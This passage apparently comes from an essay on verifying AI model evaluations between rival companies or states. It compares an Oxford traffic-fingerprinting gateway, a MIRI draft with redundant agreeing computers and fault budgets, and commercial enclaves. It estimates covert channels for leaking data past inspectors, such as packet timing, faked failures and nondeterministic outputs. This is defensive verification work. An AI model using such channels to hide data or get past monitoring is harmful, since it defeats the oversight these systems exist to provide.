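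The proposal protects one owner from everyone else. That owner can choose the chips, write the verified protocols and decide which way each diode points. An evaluator that brought its own secret tests would have to trust all those choices. The two parties could reuse the layout, but only after agreeing on each component. Even then, a proof that the protocols protect the weights would not show that they also protect the tests.

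### The Oxford gateway

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026), published by Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, assumes that the parties trust no processor in common. It proposes a gateway through which all traffic in and out of an AI data center would pass. An inspector would receive hashes of the traffic and could later demand the data behind any of them, for examination in a secure facility. This would make it hard for the operator to run secret work and send out the results.

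A packet leaving the data center goes through three stages:

1. The gateway overwrites the parts of the packet's header that the sender could choose freely. It uses random numbers to which both parties contribute. Each party's device picks a number and commits to it before seeing the other's, and the gateway combines the two bit by bit. If one device picks 1011 and the other 0110, the result is 1101. Neither party can steer it.
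2. The gateway holds the packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, so that their timing carries little information.
3. The inspector's processor computes a hash of the packets' contents and sends it to the inspector. On the way, an optical splitter, which is little more than two glass fibers fused together, gives the operator a copy. The operator computes the same hash and checks that nothing else went out.

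The operator also re-times the hashes, in case the inspector's processor is signalling through small delays. A second splitter lets the inspector confirm that the operator has not altered the hashes. Each side's electronics can be secret and untrusted because the other side sees everything they send, so the glass is the only part that both sides have to inspect.

The gateway combines two military ideas. It limits what a sender can hide in a header, as the censor in Rushby's encryption device does, and it makes the timing of messages depend less on the sender's behavior, as the Pump does. Cankaya and colleagues trace devices that rewrite traffic in this way to a 1984 paper by Simmons, who had found the hidden channel in the missile-silo monitor.

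Three kinds of leak are expected to remain, including leaks through the number and order of packets. A sender who can choose how many packets to send in each hundredth of a second can leak about 19 bits per interval over a fast link, and the order of packets from different connections could leak far more. Fixing both the number and the order would remove most of this leakage.

The operator could also leak data by faking hardware failures. A cluster of 200,000 chips would normally have about 96 failures a day. If each one cuts off an answer at any of 8,000 points, the choice of point carries about 13 bits. That makes roughly 1,250 bits a day, or almost five 256-bit encryption keys.

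By far the largest leak is in the model's answers. Rounding can make a model answer the same question slightly differently each time, so an inspector who re-runs the question has to tolerate small differences, and the operator can hide data in them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate the leak at 0.1 bits per *token*, the word or piece of a word that a model produces at each step. At full capacity, the whole cluster could leak 40 million bits per second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days.

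At the same rate, an evaluation with 1,000 answers of 500 tokens each could leak 50,000 bits if the answers left the enclave. The gateway alone would not make an evaluation double-blind, because it was designed for a case in which only the operator has secrets. So far the researchers have only simulated the gateway in software.

### Release by agreement

Naci Cankaya, the gateway's lead author, has extended the idea to the secure facility that examines the data. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes at least three separate computers in that facility. The operator trusts one, the inspector trusts another, and a third party supplies the third. Splitters feed the same input to all three. Each repeats the computation and produces its own verdict, and nothing leaves the facility unless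 the verdicts match.

Requiring the computers to agree limits what a rigged one can do. A hidden trapdoor in the inspector's computer might insert part of the operator's model into the result, but the other computers would produce a different result and the system would block the release. An attacker would have to make all of them produce the same wrong result. The draft therefore calls for computers with different hardware, software and suppliers.

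The AI chips that repeat the heavy calculations do not need to be trustworthy. A small, simple computer gives them the inputs but not the operator's claimed answer, then compares their result with that answer. A rigged chip therefore cannot produce a match without doing the calculation.

A rigged computer can still cause a disagreement on purpose, and the inspector learns one bit from whether a result appears. The draft proposes a *fault budget*, an agreed number of failures beyond which the parties investigate. If a computer could force a failure in any of 100 runs, the pattern of failures could carry 100 bits. Stopping at the third failure leaves 166,751 possible patterns, which carry about 17 bits, and stopping at the first leaves 101, which carry fewer than seven.

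The parties would also need to distinguish sabotage from accidental failures. Cankaya and colleagues use a rate of one unexpected hardware failure per 50,000 chip-hours, based on Meta's experience of training a model. Two computers with eight AI chips each would use 16,000 chip-hours over 100 ten-hour runs, and the chance of three or more accidental hardware failures in that time would be less than half a percent. Three failures would be suspicious, but they would not show which side was responsible. Software errors could also be much more common than hardware failures.

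The draft mainly protects the operator's secrets. It allows practically no leakage to the inspector, because even a few bits about a model might matter, but is less strict about leakage to the operator. An evaluator with confidential tests could not accept this, because the operator's computer, inside the operator's building, would receive a copy of every test. For a double-blind evaluation, the parties would have to contain each computer as strictly against the side that built it as against the other side.

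### One enclave or several computers

More than 100 researchers and engineers discussed both approaches at a one-day meeting in May 2026, as FAR.AI reports in *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026).

Supporters of commercial enclaves can point to working systems. Google's pilot ran a proprietary model on hardware that any company can rent. Trask and colleagues report a slowdown of less than 5 percent and now regard legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck. The security company Irregular notes that an earlier RAND report strongly recommends enclave technology, when available, for models that need protection from nation-states. If two companies already trust Intel and Google with their business, using the same suppliers for an evaluation adds little risk.

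The enclave approach also has to scale to larger models. The pilot used one H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory, whereas a one-terabyte model would need at least 13 such chips just to hold its weights, and the encrypted links between them would have to hide the timing of traffic as well as its content. Engineers can probably solve this problem. Dependence on the manufacturer is harder to remove, because the enclave's security depends on secret keys in a chip that one company designed under one government's laws. Intel might engineer defenses against physical attacks like those that recovered such keys in 2025, but this would not persuade the Chinese government to trust Intel.

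Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* treats protecting a user's data and protecting the model as two aspects of the problem. An evaluation between rivals must do both at once, protecting the data from the model's owner and the model from the data's owner.

Proponents of duplicating the check cite the history of arms control. The MIRI draft points out that researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both nuclear powers could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. An AI chip is a much worse candidate, so it makes sense to design a system that does not require both states to trust the same chip. Each state already has computers it trusts, or at least trusts more than its rival's.

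That argument is convincing about the correctness of the result, but not about secrecy. Every extra computer holds both secrets, as when a test is repeated on several makers' enclaves, and here a rival builds one of the computers. The system can block a bad result at the exit, but it cannot stop the rival's computer from trying to leak secrets by radio, through its power supply or through a bribed guard. The draft relies on shielding, monitoring and searches to prevent such leaks, but leaves open how to power the computers safely.

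The computers must also produce identical results. AI chips round the results of their calculations, so the order of additions matters. A computer that keeps three digits and adds 0.4 to 100 twice gets 100, because it rounds 100.4 down each time. If it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which it rounds to 101. Such differences can change which word a model outputs next. The draft proposes recording the order of operations and reproducing it in software, which Cankaya has demonstrated for a model with four billion parameters.

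A commenter on the online version of *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* objected that exact repetition would require freezing every layer of software and slow most work. Cankaya replied that many common programs for running models already give identical results under fixed conditions. The commenter conceded the point for running models but not for training them. An evaluation only has to run the model, so the objection is weaker for evaluations than for a treaty that covers training.

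The same commenter raised the better objection that if the system often raises false alarms, a cheater can hide among them until inspectors learn to ignore the warnings. The draft calls for testing to find typical false alarms and for an agreed procedure to investigate them, but does not specify the procedure.

The commercial enclave is clearly the better choice today for two companies, but duplication has the stronger case for two rival states, though only for the parts that decide what leaves the site. Duplicating those parts requires a few small boards and no extra copy of either secret. Duplicating the model's work would provide better evidence that the answers are genuine, but it would require putting the weights on a rival's machine.

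### A result's path through a split enclave

Suppose state A owns a model and state B owns the tests. They use a *split enclave* at a jointly guarded site, with separate computers for the questions, the model and the scoring. Data diodes connect the computers. After one run, the scoring computer produces the record "1,000 run, 830 passed". Two small boards, one from each state, then check the result.

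1. **Loading the model.** State A loads the weights from a disk and announces their hash. The RECON Guard's seals are the precedent, but the CIA had a security officer who decided what deserved a seal. Here nobody vouches that A has loaded the model it really uses. The Oxford gateway could help. If it had recorded hashes of A's normal traffic, B could pick some past answers at random and require the loaded model to reproduce them.

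2. **Sending the questions.** A diode carries B's 1,000 questions to the model's computer. Military networks have used diodes this way for years, with secrets on the receiving side only. In this case the questions are secret too, so the receiving computer ends up with both states' secrets.

3. **Returning the answers.** A second diode carries the answers to the scoring computer. Rushby's censor guarded a similar path, but it checked short headers with a fixed form, while the answers are free text and have to stay inside. B may also doubt that the loaded model wrote them. If A had faked 50 of the 1,000 answers, repeating 60 chosen at random would expose at least one fake with a probability of about 96 percent, but B would want to repeat them on a computer that it trusts.

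4. **Scoring.** B's secret program grades the answers and counts 830 passes. In a MILS system, evaluators would read a program whose output mattered this much. A may not read this one. The parties could first run it on a public model to see whether the grades looked fair, but a dishonest program might recognize the public model and grade it correctly.

5. **Checking the record.** Both boards check the two counts and calculate the score, 0.83, and a comparison circuit releases it only if they agree. The precedent is the NSA's rule about redundant, independent filters. When an American guard's filters disagree, however, its owner can open them up and find the fault. Here each state would suspect the other's board, and the failed run would already have used up part of the fault budget.

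6. **Releasing the score.** At a time fixed in advance, a display shows 0.83 to both delegations, as an information barrier shows its green or red light. In the United States an authorizing official would decide whether to accept the risk of the few bits that the score could still hide. Two rival states would each need an official to accept it before the run, and if either refused, nobody could overrule the refusal.
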